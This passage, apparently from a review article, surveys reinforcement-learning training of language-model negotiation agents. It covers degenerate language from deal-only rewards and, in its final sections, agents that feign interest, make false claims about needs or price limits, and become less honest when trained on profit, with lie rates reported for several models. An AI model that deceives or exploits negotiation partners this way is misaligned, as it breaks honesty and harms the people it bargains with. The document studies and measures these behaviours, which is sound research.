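Kong and colleagues' results come closest to such a comparison. Adding persuasive techniques to a plain model raised its agreement rate by about 4 percentage points, while improving how it read prices raised the rate by 13. But the techniques were chosen at random from a list, and a model trained for persuasion might use words more effectively.

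Other studies also found the clearest changes in the offers. Tabacof and Joglekar's untrained sellers named at least one contract term in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. Two of their larger trained sellers did so in 77% and almost 100%, usually proposing more than two thirds of the contract in that message. Those opening contracts would have earned the sellers 0.74 and 0.76 if the buyers had accepted them, and the final deals earned only about 0.13 less. Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether the openings caused the gains.

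### When imitation and reinforcement pull in opposite directions

Before training any models, Bergemann and colleagues had five existing ones play 15,000 negotiations against each other. OpenAI's o3, as the seller, opened at three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. In its completed deals, it captured 77% of the surplus (the gap between the two sides' reservation prices), and it still reached a deal 96% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the buyer, conceded fastest and had the lowest share of the surplus and the lowest agreement rate. An agent can ask for a lot without losing deals, provided that it makes concessions afterwards.

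They then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They were then trained with reinforcement learning by negotiating against OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. But the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The larger model's agreement rate as a seller rose to 99%, and its share per deal ended at 40%, almost where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the flaw in their reward described earlier.

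The shares count only completed deals, which makes imitation look better than it was for the larger seller. Counting failed talks as zero, this seller captured about 38% of all the available surplus before training. After imitation it can't have captured more than about 34%, because its share per deal did not exceed 68% in any price range and more than half of its talks failed. After reinforcement learning it captured about 40%.

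The smaller buyer is an exception, because imitation also raised its agreement rate, from 54% to 70%. Its share of all the available surplus rose from about 12% to 28%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak at first that the examples taught it how to negotiate at all.

The models were also tested against o3-mini, which played no part in training. The 14-billion-parameter seller showed the same swing, with agreement falling from 95% to 41% and then returning to 96%. What the models learned by imitating examples carried over well to o3-mini. On the cheapest fifth of the goods, the untrained 8-billion-parameter buyer captured less than 2% of the surplus in its deals with o3-mini. After imitation it captured 32%, close to its results on expensive goods. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 undid most of this gain.

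The 8-billion-parameter seller also agreed to losing sales more often with the new partner, o3-mini. When no price could suit both sides, it agreed to a losing sale 4% of the time before training and 0.25% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 6.5% against o3-mini and 4% against the familiar GPT-4.1.

### Four sizes of seller

To measure how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on model size, Tabacof and Joglekar trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as the practice buyers. The test buyers were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Each version of the seller played the same 1,152 negotiations, with 64 scenarios in each of nine types of business, played once with each test buyer.

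The scores use the reward's scale, on which no deal counts as −0.3, and the gains are over the same model before training:

| Model size (parameters) | Gain at the standard learning rate | Score at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | +0.078 | 0.623 |

Small models barely learned to negotiate at the standard learning rate, or step size, partly because it was too low for them. Tripling it raised the 4.5-billion-parameter model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089, more than the 31-billion-parameter model had gained at the standard rate. The 2.3-billion-parameter model also improved. For the two larger models, the higher rate had no detectable advantage over training for roughly twice as many steps at the standard rate.

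Size still made a difference. Even at the higher rate, the trained 2.3-billion-parameter seller scored 0.460, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 without any training. We can't assume this trend holds generally, because the two smaller models also have a different internal design. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

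They also ran the two test buyers as sellers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504, so the trained 12-billion-parameter seller beat both, though its untrained version had already matched them. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller is more useful to a business that wants to run its own agent, because training brought it level with the two large models, as far as the test could detect, and it fits on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

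Tabacof and Joglekar left used-car sales out of training to test whether the sellers could handle an unfamiliar type of business. Only two of the eight trained versions they compared showed a clear gain there. This test had 128 negotiations per seller, so it could have missed small improvements.

A ninth trained seller would have looked like one of the most successful if it had been tested only against OpenAI buyers. Tabacof and Joglekar produced it by training the 2.3-billion model at ten times the standard rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 points higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as the practice buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other versions of this model, the difference was 0.032 to 0.079. If the untrained seller's difference was in that range, training raised the score against GPT-5.6-Terra by about 0.10 to 0.12,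 and the score against Claude Sonnet 5 stayed the same or fell slightly. The seller's messages also deteriorated, with fragments of code and stock openings.

### Comparing the designs

The designs differ most in which component decides what:

| System | Chooses the move | Sets the price | Writes the text | How the system detects a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | trained policy | trained policy | retrieval | formal acceptance |
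| Deng and colleagues | trained policy | frozen language model | frozen language model | language model as judge |
| Kong and colleagues | prompted language model | random draw within limits | language model | language model as judge |
| Liu, Bergemann, Tabacof and their colleagues | trained language model | trained language model | trained language model | typed move |

Designers have the most direct control over a separate policy. They can delete an act, rewrite its instruction or replace the policy for one kind of product without changing the language model. Deng and colleagues' version doesn't control the price, but a designer could add that by combining the trained policy with a pricing program like the one in FishBargain, or by adding price levels to the list of acts.

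A designer can't adjust a fully trained model's strategy in this way but can still enforce limits from outside. A program can check each typed offer and block any that exceeds the budget before the other side sees it. This check covers only the contents of the typed move, and neither design controls claims in the prose about the goods or the agent's own limits.

A separate policy is also easier to inspect, because it assigns a probability to each of 11 named acts at every turn. A fully trained model leaves a log of typed moves and, in Liu and colleagues' system, its private reasoning. That reasoning doesn't reliably explain why the model made an offer. In the cologne sale, the trained buyer reasoned that $30 was well above the seller's cost, although it had no access to that cost.

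The separate policy needed much less training. Deng and colleagues used 1,000 practice negotiations and adjusted only a small model, while Liu and colleagues used about 30,700 negotiations, and Tabacof and Joglekar used about 13,300 for each seller at the standard rate. Bergemann and colleagues trained their models on eight high-end graphics processors. However, the separate policy can be more expensive to run, because it still needs a large frozen language model for every message, whereas a company can run a trained 4.5-billion-parameter model on its own hardware.

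All of these training methods depend on a simulated partner. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning from conversations with real customers instead. A company deploys its agent for days or weeks and records the conversations and their outcomes. It then trains a model to predict, from the conversation so far and a candidate reply, how well the negotiation will end. The language model learns to write replies that score well on this prediction, and the company deploys the new version and repeats the process. Customers would have to put up with the agent's early mistakes. Jiang and colleagues report better results than with other training methods in six negotiation games, but language models played the customers in those games.

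The results don't show whether a separate move policy or a fully trained model bargains better. Deng and colleagues measured progress towards a target price against ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues measured a share of the range between budget and cost, and Tabacof and Joglekar measured the value of a contract with up to ten terms. None of them tested both designs in the same game with the same partner. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that their sellers have no separate layer of acts, but they didn't train a version with one. A fair comparison would train both designs from the same language model, with the same reward and the same number of practice negotiations.

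The three studies from 2026 didn't test their agents with people either. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that people may bargain and communicate quite differently from language models. A reward of 0.77 against another language model therefore doesn't rule out a collapse like the one He and colleagues saw with people.

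## Degenerate language and how to prevent it

Training on the deal alone can ruin an agent's language as well as drive people away without a deal. The risk is greatest in word-level training, where the same network parameters determine what the agent asks for and how it words the request. If the agent writes "i need need ball" instead of "i need the ball" and still gets the ball, it earns the same reward, because the reward doesn't depend on grammar.

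*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) warns that agents can earn high rewards in simulation by finding sequences of words that nobody can interpret. A person would ask what such a message meant, but the partner model has to reply to any string of words, even one unlike anything in its training data. Some of those replies will happen to be concessions.

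Repetition can also start by chance. Suppose a buyer happens to write "i can pick it up" in a few early negotiations that go well. Training makes the sentence more likely, so it appears in more good deals and shares the credit for them, which reinforces it further. The agent then rarely tries other openings that would have worked equally well. Imitation training would correct this, because people vary their wording, but a reward based on the deal does not.

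### How people rated the agents

He and colleagues trained word-level agents for the price game on utility, fairness or length. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the utility agent's messages and 100% of the fairness and length agents' messages. The utility agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The length agent, playing the buyer, told the seller twice that the fitness tracker was "in good condition condition".

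After each conversation, workers rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown "reasonable human behavior". People who had talked to another person gave an average of 4.3 in the price game and 4.6 in DealOrNoDeal. The agents scored lower:

| Training | Words, price game | Acts, price game | Words, DealOrNoDeal | Acts, DealOrNoDeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
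| Utility | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These ratings cover more than language, since stubborn bargaining can also seem unreasonable. The act-level agent took its sentences from human dialogues both before and after reinforcement learning, so the fall in its rating from 3.3 to 2.8 in the price game probably reflects its choice of moves. The word-level agent's rating fell by 1.3 points, and its language is a likely reason for much of the difference between the two falls. In DealOrNoDeal, the act-level agent's rating fell by 0.4 points and the word-level agent's by 2.1.

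Agents with poor language sometimes still scored well on the objective they were trained for. The word-level length agent averaged 13.8 utterances in price negotiations, compared with 11.8 for the act-level one. In DealOrNoDeal, the word-level fairness agent averaged 5.7 points and its partners 5.9, a gap of 0.2, while the act-level fairness agent had a gap of 1.2. The word-level fairness agent's conversations also seemed natural. He et al. explain that most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them immediately, so it had little time to repeat itself.

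### Mixing in human examples

For the word-level agents in DealOrNoDeal, He and colleagues used Lewis and colleagues' published program but turned off its main safeguard against degenerate language to make the comparison with act-level training fair. The ratings therefore show the effect of a deal-only reward without that safeguard, and a better-protected word-level agent might have done better.

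To prevent degenerate language, researchers keep training the agent on human dialogues during reinforcement learning. After every four reinforcement learning updates, Lewis and colleagues made one imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples, with a step size five times that of the reinforcement learning updates. They also kept the partner agent's parameters fixed.

Even so, their agent moved slightly away from human wording. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. On human messages not used in training, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Because this difference compounds with each word, the trained agent would be only about 58% as likely as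 the imitator to produce a typical eight-word human message.

Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse English. An agent that has learned to refuse poor offers will give a low probability to a human message accepting one, however good its grammar. Lewis and colleagues make this point, and another of their measures supports it. They had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the rank of the one a person had actually sent. Its average rank was 522nd for the imitator and 518th after reinforcement learning, so by this measure the agent had not drifted. With rollouts the average rank was 844th, although rollouts affect only which message the agent picks.

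Mixing in human examples does not always prevent degenerate language. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) trained a similar word-level agent for DealOrNoDeal with the same four-to-one ratio. Its perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and it went from using 109 different messages across the test scenarios to using 5. With those five messages it averaged 7.61 points against the simulated partner, about twice its score before this training.

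The agent had learned that the partner would give in if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one published conversation, the agent writes "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner, for whom the hat is worth 6 of the 10 points, replies that it has to have the hat, then gives it up. Every sentence is grammatical, so a check for broken English would miss this behavior.

Mixing in more human examples keeps the language more natural but can limit the reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested this outside negotiation, on MultiWoz, a set of conversations in which a system answers requests such as finding a train. A program scores the system on whether it supplies the information the user asked for. Without imitation updates, word-level training raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, but perplexity rose from 4.0 to 17.1. The system had learned to string together placeholders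 for train numbers and days, which scored well. One imitation update for every hundred reinforcement updates made the replies more readable, but the success rate rose less.

### The story that Facebook shut down its bots

The language drift at Facebook became a news story at the end of July 2017. HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate* quoted two of the programs' messages. One read "I can can I I everything else", and the other began "Balls have zero to me" and repeated "to me" seven more times. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

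Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper with Lewis, responded on July 31. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) reports that he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He said that changing the parameters of an experiment is not shutting down AI. If it were, he wrote in a passage quoted by Netimperative, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a program. The negotiating agents had never been part of a Facebook product.

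The paper supports Batra's account. When the language drifted, the researchers kept one agent fixed and kept training the other. The fixed agent had learned from human dialogues, and the imitation updates kept pulling the other agent back towards them. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, took Batra's post to mean that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots to speak only English. That is closer to what happened, but the published method has no rule requiring English.

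It is harder to decide whether the programs had "invented a language". Batra said that programs, like people, can use shortcuts to get a point across, and that researchers had long studied agents that develop their own languages. The Register described the messages as hardly language at all. Repeating "to me" might indicate a quantity, or the network could have been stuck in a loop. The two quoted messages alone can't settle the question, but researchers could test it by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent's replies or its final split changed.

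### Learning the codes from data

Act-level training with stored human sentences avoids language drift, but designers have to write the acts and parsing rules for each game. Learned sentence codes also separate the choice of move from its wording, without needing handwritten acts or rules. A network learns the codes from human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then changes only which code the agent chooses.

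Yarats and Lewis based their codes on what a message does to the rest of the negotiation. They trained their DealOrNoDeal agent in four steps:

1. One network assigns each human message to one of 50 codes. Another receives only the codes so far and predicts the next message and the deal that the talks are heading towards. Training favors the codes that make these predictions most accurate.
2. A generator learns to turn a code and the earlier messages into the message that the person wrote. It doesn't receive the agent's private values, so they can affect the wording only through the codes and the conversation so far.
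3. A code policy learns to predict which code a person would choose next, given the conversation and that person's values.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the code policy and leaves everything else fixed.

In a game with two books, a hat and two balls, for example, "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball" had the same code. Both messages propose the same division, although the first describes what the partner gets and the second what the speaker gets. Codes based on the wording of messages would be more likely to differ for the two.

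This agent repeated a message in only 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% when Yarats and Lewis applied reinforcement learning to the whole network and mixed in imitation updates. In a test with 1,415 conversations, people also rated the agents' language quality from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning lowered the rating of the agent with codes from 3.68 to 3.60, and that of a word-level agent like the one from 2017 from 3.56 to 3.52. Human partners got 3.85. The agent with codes was rated higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but these ratings don't show that codes prevented a decline, because the word-level agent's rating hardly fell either.

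Zhao and colleagues used a much larger set of codes. Each code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values, which gives about 10 trillion combinations. Their network learned the codes by trying to reproduce human replies, instead of predicting how the negotiation would continue. The results for their two agents against the same simulated partner were:

| Agent | Perplexity before and after | Different messages before and after | Points after |
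|---|---|---|---|
| Words, with imitation updates | 5.23 → 8.23 | 109 → 5 | 7.61 |
| Learned codes, no imitation updates | 5.35 → 6.14 | 58 → 202 | 7.27 |

The agent with codes stayed much closer to human wording and gave up only 0.34 points. On MultiWoz, a similar system matched the word-level system's 79% success rate, while its perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22. Its replies still became less like the human ones, with their score for overlap in wording falling from 19.1 to 12.8 out of 100, but the word-level system's score fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

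Freezing the generator protects the language only if the generator was trained on the kind of codes that the policy will choose. In one version, Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on codes chosen by a network that received the human reply as input. When codes were then chosen without access to the reply, perplexity was 80, even before any reinforcement learning. Training the generator on the policy's own choices from the start reduced this to 5.35. They also tried codes made of continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols, but reinforcement learning was unstable with them. They suspect that it moved the numbers into ranges that were absent from the generator's training.

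### Repeating a demand in good English

Separating moves from text doesn't stop an agent from repeating the same move. In the fitness tracker conversation described earlier, the act-level length agent asked for $36 three times in different words: "consider taking 36", "how about 36?" and "would you accept 36?" People had written all three sentences, and none is odd by itself, but the seller had already refused.

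Learned codes have the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues published two conversations with their code-based agent. In both, the agent asks for a division, the partner wants something else, and the agent asks for the same division in different words. The partner then gives in, and the agent gets all 10 points. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent also asked about preferences and made varied offers, but in these two conversations it uses much the same tactic as the word-level agent. A reworded demand counts as a new message in the total of 202 different messages. The 1% figure from Yarats and Lewis has a similar weakness because it covers only exact repetitions.

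Better wording may make such an agent less irritating. In the price game, an agent rewarded for longer dialogues scored 3.0 for human-likeness when trained to choose dialogue acts, and 1.9 when trained to choose words. But to stop the repeated demands, designers have to change the reward, the practice partner or the rules for choosing moves.

### Leaked code and stock openings in large models

A large language model starts with much better English than the networks of 2017, but training all its weights on deal utility can still damage its language. To limit this, Tabacof and Joglekar added a training penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty serves the same purpose as imitation updates but needs no human dialogues.

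The penalty did not prevent degenerate language in the 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the standard learning rate. In 91.6% of the seller's turns, the text shown to the buyer contained a fragment of the code for its typed move, such as a stray bracket. The seller began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", up from 16.1% before training. Across 1,152 negotiations, it also sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". When talks failed, it repeated the same kind of refusal for all twelve of its turns.

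The reward included a deduction for turns that a program could not parse, but this hardly affected the leaks because the program checked only the typed move, not the message. A stray bracket in the message usually left the move readable. Only 2.8% of the seller's turns failed to parse, so the deduction averaged about 0.0014 points per negotiation. A format penalty can prevent these leaks only if its program also checks the message.

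Stock openings also appeared in sellers with clean formatting. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at three times the standard rate began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for the one trained longer at the standard rate. The two 12-billion-parameter sellers did so in 37.6% and 39.6% of their turns. The 31-billion-parameter seller leaked no code and closed a deal in every test negotiation, so a stock opening is a much milder problem than a leak. A customer who deals with the same agent every week might still find it tiresome, but the tests used only simulated buyers.

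Distance from the original model was a poor guide to which seller had gone wrong. The 31-billion-parameter seller had moved further (0.437) than the small seller with the leaks (0.313). Tabacof and Joglekar had set four checks in advance: the agreement rate, the share of unparseable turns, the length of the talks and a reading of sample transcripts. The large seller passed all four and the small one failed three. They added the count of stock openings after they already had results, so those figures are better for spotting a problem than for ranking the models.

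### Checking for degenerate language

These failures need different checks:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages made up by the three commonest sentences | an agent with only a few sentences | the same demand in new words |
| Perplexity on human messages | drift away from human wording | whether the cause is grammar or strategy |
| Human ratings | broken, confusing or irritating messages | small changes in a small test |
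| Repeated moves after a refusal | stubborn demands in fluent sentences | garbled wording |
| Searches for code, placeholders and stock openings | faults that a parser ignores | faults that nobody thought to search for |

Perplexity is more useful alongside the reward. Zhao and colleagues measured both at intervals during training and plotted the highest reward that an agent reached without exceeding each level of perplexity. With a perplexity limit of 7, for example, their agent with codes would qualify but their final word-level agent would not. Designers can then compare agents at the same level of drift, instead of choosing the one with the highest reward and checking its language afterwards.

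Human ratings depend on what raters are asked. He et al. asked whether behavior was reasonable, while Yarats and Lewis asked about language quality. Asking both questions about the same conversations would help distinguish bad wording from bad bargaining.

A program has to compare offers, not just wording, to detect repeated moves. In the conversation about the fitness tracker, every price the buyer names is $36, but it never sends the same sentence twice, so a search for repeated messages finds nothing.

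## Feigned interest and other deceptive moves

A fluent message that repeats nothing can still mislead the other side. The best-known example is the feigned interest that Lewis and colleagues reported in 2017. Their agent learned word by word and planned its messages with rollouts, so the example is not direct evidence about agents trained to choose among separate moves.

### Two hats and four worthless books

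The published dialogue has a pool of four books, two hats and one ball:

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent needed only the two hats to score the maximum of 10. It opened by offering the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, writing that "the ball is not going to give me anything". The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted.

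| Division | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request: books and hats for the agent | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: hats for the agent | 10 | 6 |
| One hat each, everything else for the person | 5 | 8 |

Giving up the four books cost the agent nothing, and Lewis and colleagues present the exchange as learned deception.

The agent never said that it liked books, though. The only literally false statement in the conversation is the person's, because the ball was worth 2 points to them. They may have meant only that 2 points wasn't enough.

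### A bluff or a high opening bid

The argument for calling this deception is that the request implied the agent wanted the books. People usually ask for things they want, so giving up the books looked like a sacrifice. If the agent had asked only for the hats, the person might have tried to get one of them, which would have raised the person's score from 6 to 8 and halved the agent's. Asking for the books first gave the agent something to concede other than a hat.

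But an ordinary high opening bid would look the same as feigned interest. The agent asked for "everything else" without naming the books, and it had no reason to leave them out because they didn't affect its score. An agent that was indifferent to books would sometimes ask for them, especially after learning to talk by imitating people, who also ask for more than they end up with. In another published dialogue, a person asks for all the books and hats, although each hat is worth only 1 point to them, and later settles for the books alone.

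In a third dialogue, the agent did just as well without the tactic. It valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. In its first message it offered the person the balls and asked for the book and the hat, and it held to that demand. It again scored 10 points to the person's 6. Two conversations can't show which opening works better, but they show that the agent didn't always pretend to want items it didn't value.

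Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they don't give a rate, say which of their four systems produced the cases, or count how often people and the supervised model did the same. They also didn't test what would have happened if the agent had asked for the hats at once. They expected the supervised model to give deceptive messages a low probability, because the people in the data were generally honest, and they expected planning for reward to favor such messages if they increased the reward. If so, adding rollouts or reinforcement learning to the same model should make feigned interest more common, which could be tested by comparing the versions.

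"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" also describes deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs. An agent using rollouts can choose a misleading message without forming any such hypothesis. It may ask for the books and hats simply because its simulated conversations ended in slightly better deals after that request than after a request for the hats alone.

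As described earlier, the same agents tended to start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. This is closer to a false statement than the request for books was, because the agent had not agreed to anything. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless class it as a failure of coherence, perhaps because the rest of the message makes clear that there is no agreement. Their explanation, that the agent uses words it predicts will help get its offer accepted, also fits feigned interest.

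### An agent with claims on its list of moves

In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, an earlier study, Efstathiou and Lemon (2014) trained an agent to choose among moves in a much simpler game. The agent traded wheat, rock and sheep with a rule-based opponent. It needed four wheat and five rocks to win, and its opponent needed four wheat and five sheep. Neither could see what the other held. In each round, the game randomly changed each player's stock, and then each player could propose swapping one resource for another.

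At first the program could make any of the six possible swaps or do nothing. Efstathiou and Lemon then added three claims, "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" and "I really need sheep". The reward was 1,000 for a win, 500 for a draw and −100 for a loss, with nothing extra for making a claim. They also reprogrammed the opponent to treat the claims as true. After "I really need rock", the opponent became less likely to give the program rock and more likely to give it wheat or sheep.

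The last two columns here are calculated from the published counts of moves, assuming that these cover the test games:

| Set-up | Program wins | Opponent wins | Claims per game | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims available | 49.5% | 45.6% | 0 | – |
| Opponent believes claims | 59.2% | 39.8% | 7.8 | 0.01% |
| Opponent stops trading if it catches the program | 53.2% | 45.2% | 7.7 | 3.6% |
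| Opponent wins if it catches the program | 36.1% | 61.2% | 1.0 | 99.9% |

Efstathiou and Lemon report in their abstract that the program learned to win an additional 15.47% of games against a strong rule-based adversary. That figure is the increase in its winning margin, from 3.9 to 19.4 percentage points, while the share of games it won rose by 9.7 points. The two tests also used different opponents, and the original one ignored all claims. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn to exploit an opponent that believes it, but not how well the same claims would work on a person who might doubt them.

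The program also did this almost entirely with true statements. It did need wheat and rock, and it claimed to need sheep only 18 times in more than 156,000 claims. But a player who says "I really need rock" seems to imply that it needs the other resources less. The opponent held back its rocks and gave up sheep, which it needed to win. The program then sold some of those sheep back for rocks.

Penalties for being caught changed this behavior in an unexpected way. The chance of being caught was one in ten for the first claim and rose with each claim, reaching certainty at the tenth. When the penalty was an end to trading, the program made about as many claims per game as before. When the penalty was losing the game, it made only about one claim per game, nearly always the outright lie about sheep.

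The training was too short to show how this strategy would have developed. Efstathiou and Lemon gave the program 350,000 practice games with the harsher penalty, compared with 1.5 million in the first two set-ups, and they expected better results from more training. A program that had learned never to make claims would have won about as often as the original one. The penalty also did not favor true claims over false ones, because both carried the same risk of exposure.

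### What counts as deception

Whether these cases count as deception depends on the definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the philosophical debate. One traditional definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. Critics find this too broad because it includes honest mistakes, and many require an intention to mislead. Others would also include omissions that leave a false belief in place.

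Intention is hard to establish for a program. It is easier to ask whether a statement is false, what it could lead the other side to believe, and whether training or planning selected it for that effect. The first two questions give these answers:

| Move | Is it a false statement? | What it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for four worthless books | no | the books have some value to the agent |
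| "I really need rock", when rock and wheat are both needed | no | wheat matters less |
| "I really need sheep", when sheep are useless | yes | sheep matter most |
| "I can go no higher" than $30, with a budget of $56 | yes | the buyer will leave if the price is higher |
| "Deal", followed by a counter-offer | yes | the talks are over |
| Asking far more than the lowest acceptable price | no | the seller's limit is higher than it is |

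A useful count of deceptive moves should keep lies and misleading requests separate, and compare both with what people do in the same game. Counting only false statements would find no deception by the 2017 agent and almost none in what Efstathiou and Lemon's program said to the believing opponent. But if the count included everything that could mislead, ordinary haggling would qualify, since a seller who opens high also hides the lowest price they would accept.

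### False sentences that no policy chose

He and colleagues report that their act-level agents insisted on a price, but they give no count of deceptive messages. The price game they used had no act for claiming a need or stating a final limit, so the policy could bluff only through the prices it named. In DealOrNoDeal, a proposal includes a full division of the items, so an act-level policy could ask for items that were worthless to it and later give them up. The published results don't show whether it ever did.

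Their system can still send a falsehood that the policy never chose, such as a retrieved claim that a television has no scratches. Unlike feigned interest, this claim can't be reinforced in training for its effect, because a practice partner that receives only acts can't respond to it. It can mislead a buyer all the same. Preventing it requires checking the generator's output against the advertisement, whereas preventing feigned interest requires changing the reward, the practice partner or the permitted moves.

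### Honesty after training on profit

Language models can make false claims in any words they like, and researchers have begun to measure how training on profit affects these claims. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each round, the buyer and seller each simultaneously submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a range.

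Another model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation along with both negotiators' true limits and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 means an outright lie about one's own limit, a 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and a 2 means withholding information without misleading. Higher scores mean openness against the speaker's own interest.

The five untrained models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the better-informed side. In one conversation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have accepted as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30, which the buyer paid. However, these models generally didn't benefit from dishonesty. When only the seller knew both limits, the seller got the smaller share of the bargaining range with all five models.

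Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own share of the range, with 0 for no deal. They used two variants of policy gradient, called GRPO and CISPO, and kept the other side fixed. The table gives the changes in the condition used for training, where the trained side knew both limits:

| Trained side | Method | Change in price, as a share of the range | Change in honesty rating |
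|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

In all four cases, the trained side got better prices and a lower honesty rating. The CISPO seller's average sale price was above the most the buyer should have paid, although its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points. The reward had no term for lying, and a small penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the change. The untrained models tested were already misleading, so it's safer to say that this training strengthened an existing tendency than to conclude, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues do, that deception emerges from maximizing utility alone.

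Tougher prices may also explain part of the fall in honesty. In two published conversations about a bag of salt, the seller's limit is $4.52 and the buyer's is $6.17. Before training, the seller talks about a fair price and asks for $5.50. After both sides trained together, it uses nearly the same words but asks for $7.00. The judge gave the first seller a 2 and the second a 0, the score for an outright lie. The excerpts contain only the first round, and the second sale closed in round two, so the seller may have lied in its next message. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the language stayed bland while the offers changed. As with the 2017 dialogue, the result is ambiguous, because a judge that counts a very high price as dishonest can't separate deception from hard bargaining.

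The ratings also shifted somewhat for untrained sides. The untrained seller's honesty rating fell by about 0.1 in several comparisons with a trained buyer. This happened because its conversations had changed while its weights stayed the same, so a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence of an effect of training. The drops for the trained sides were at least three times as large.

### Does lying pay?

The best evidence on this point comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 language models negotiated with one another in cases adapted from business-school courses. Here too a language model judged whether the negotiators lied. The researchers didn't tell it which model had written which messages, and they checked its judgments against human annotations and other judges.

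Lie rates varied widely across models, with Gemini 3 Pro at 39.9%, GPT-5.2 at 33.9% and Grok-4 at 11.3%. They also depended on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23.3% of cases when negotiating several issues and in 50.4% when negotiating only a price. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when only the price is open, negotiators rely on claims about costs, urgency or other quotes, which the other side can't check. By that reasoning, an agent should have more reason to lie in a price-only game like CraigslistBargain than in DealOrNoDeal.

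Zhu and colleagues found that in 3,270 completed deals with several issues, the side that lied more also tended to get a larger share of the surplus, meaning the joint gain over having no deal. With the other side unchanged, always lying was associated with a share 3.23 percentage points larger than never lying. This association is small and may not be causal, since a model that lies more may also bargain harder in other ways. The analysis includes only deals that benefited both sides, so it omits any talks that failed because of a lie.

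Models could get good results with a low lie rate. The two models with the largest average shares, GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-Fast, had lie rates of 22.6% and 18.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, which lied far more than either, came third.

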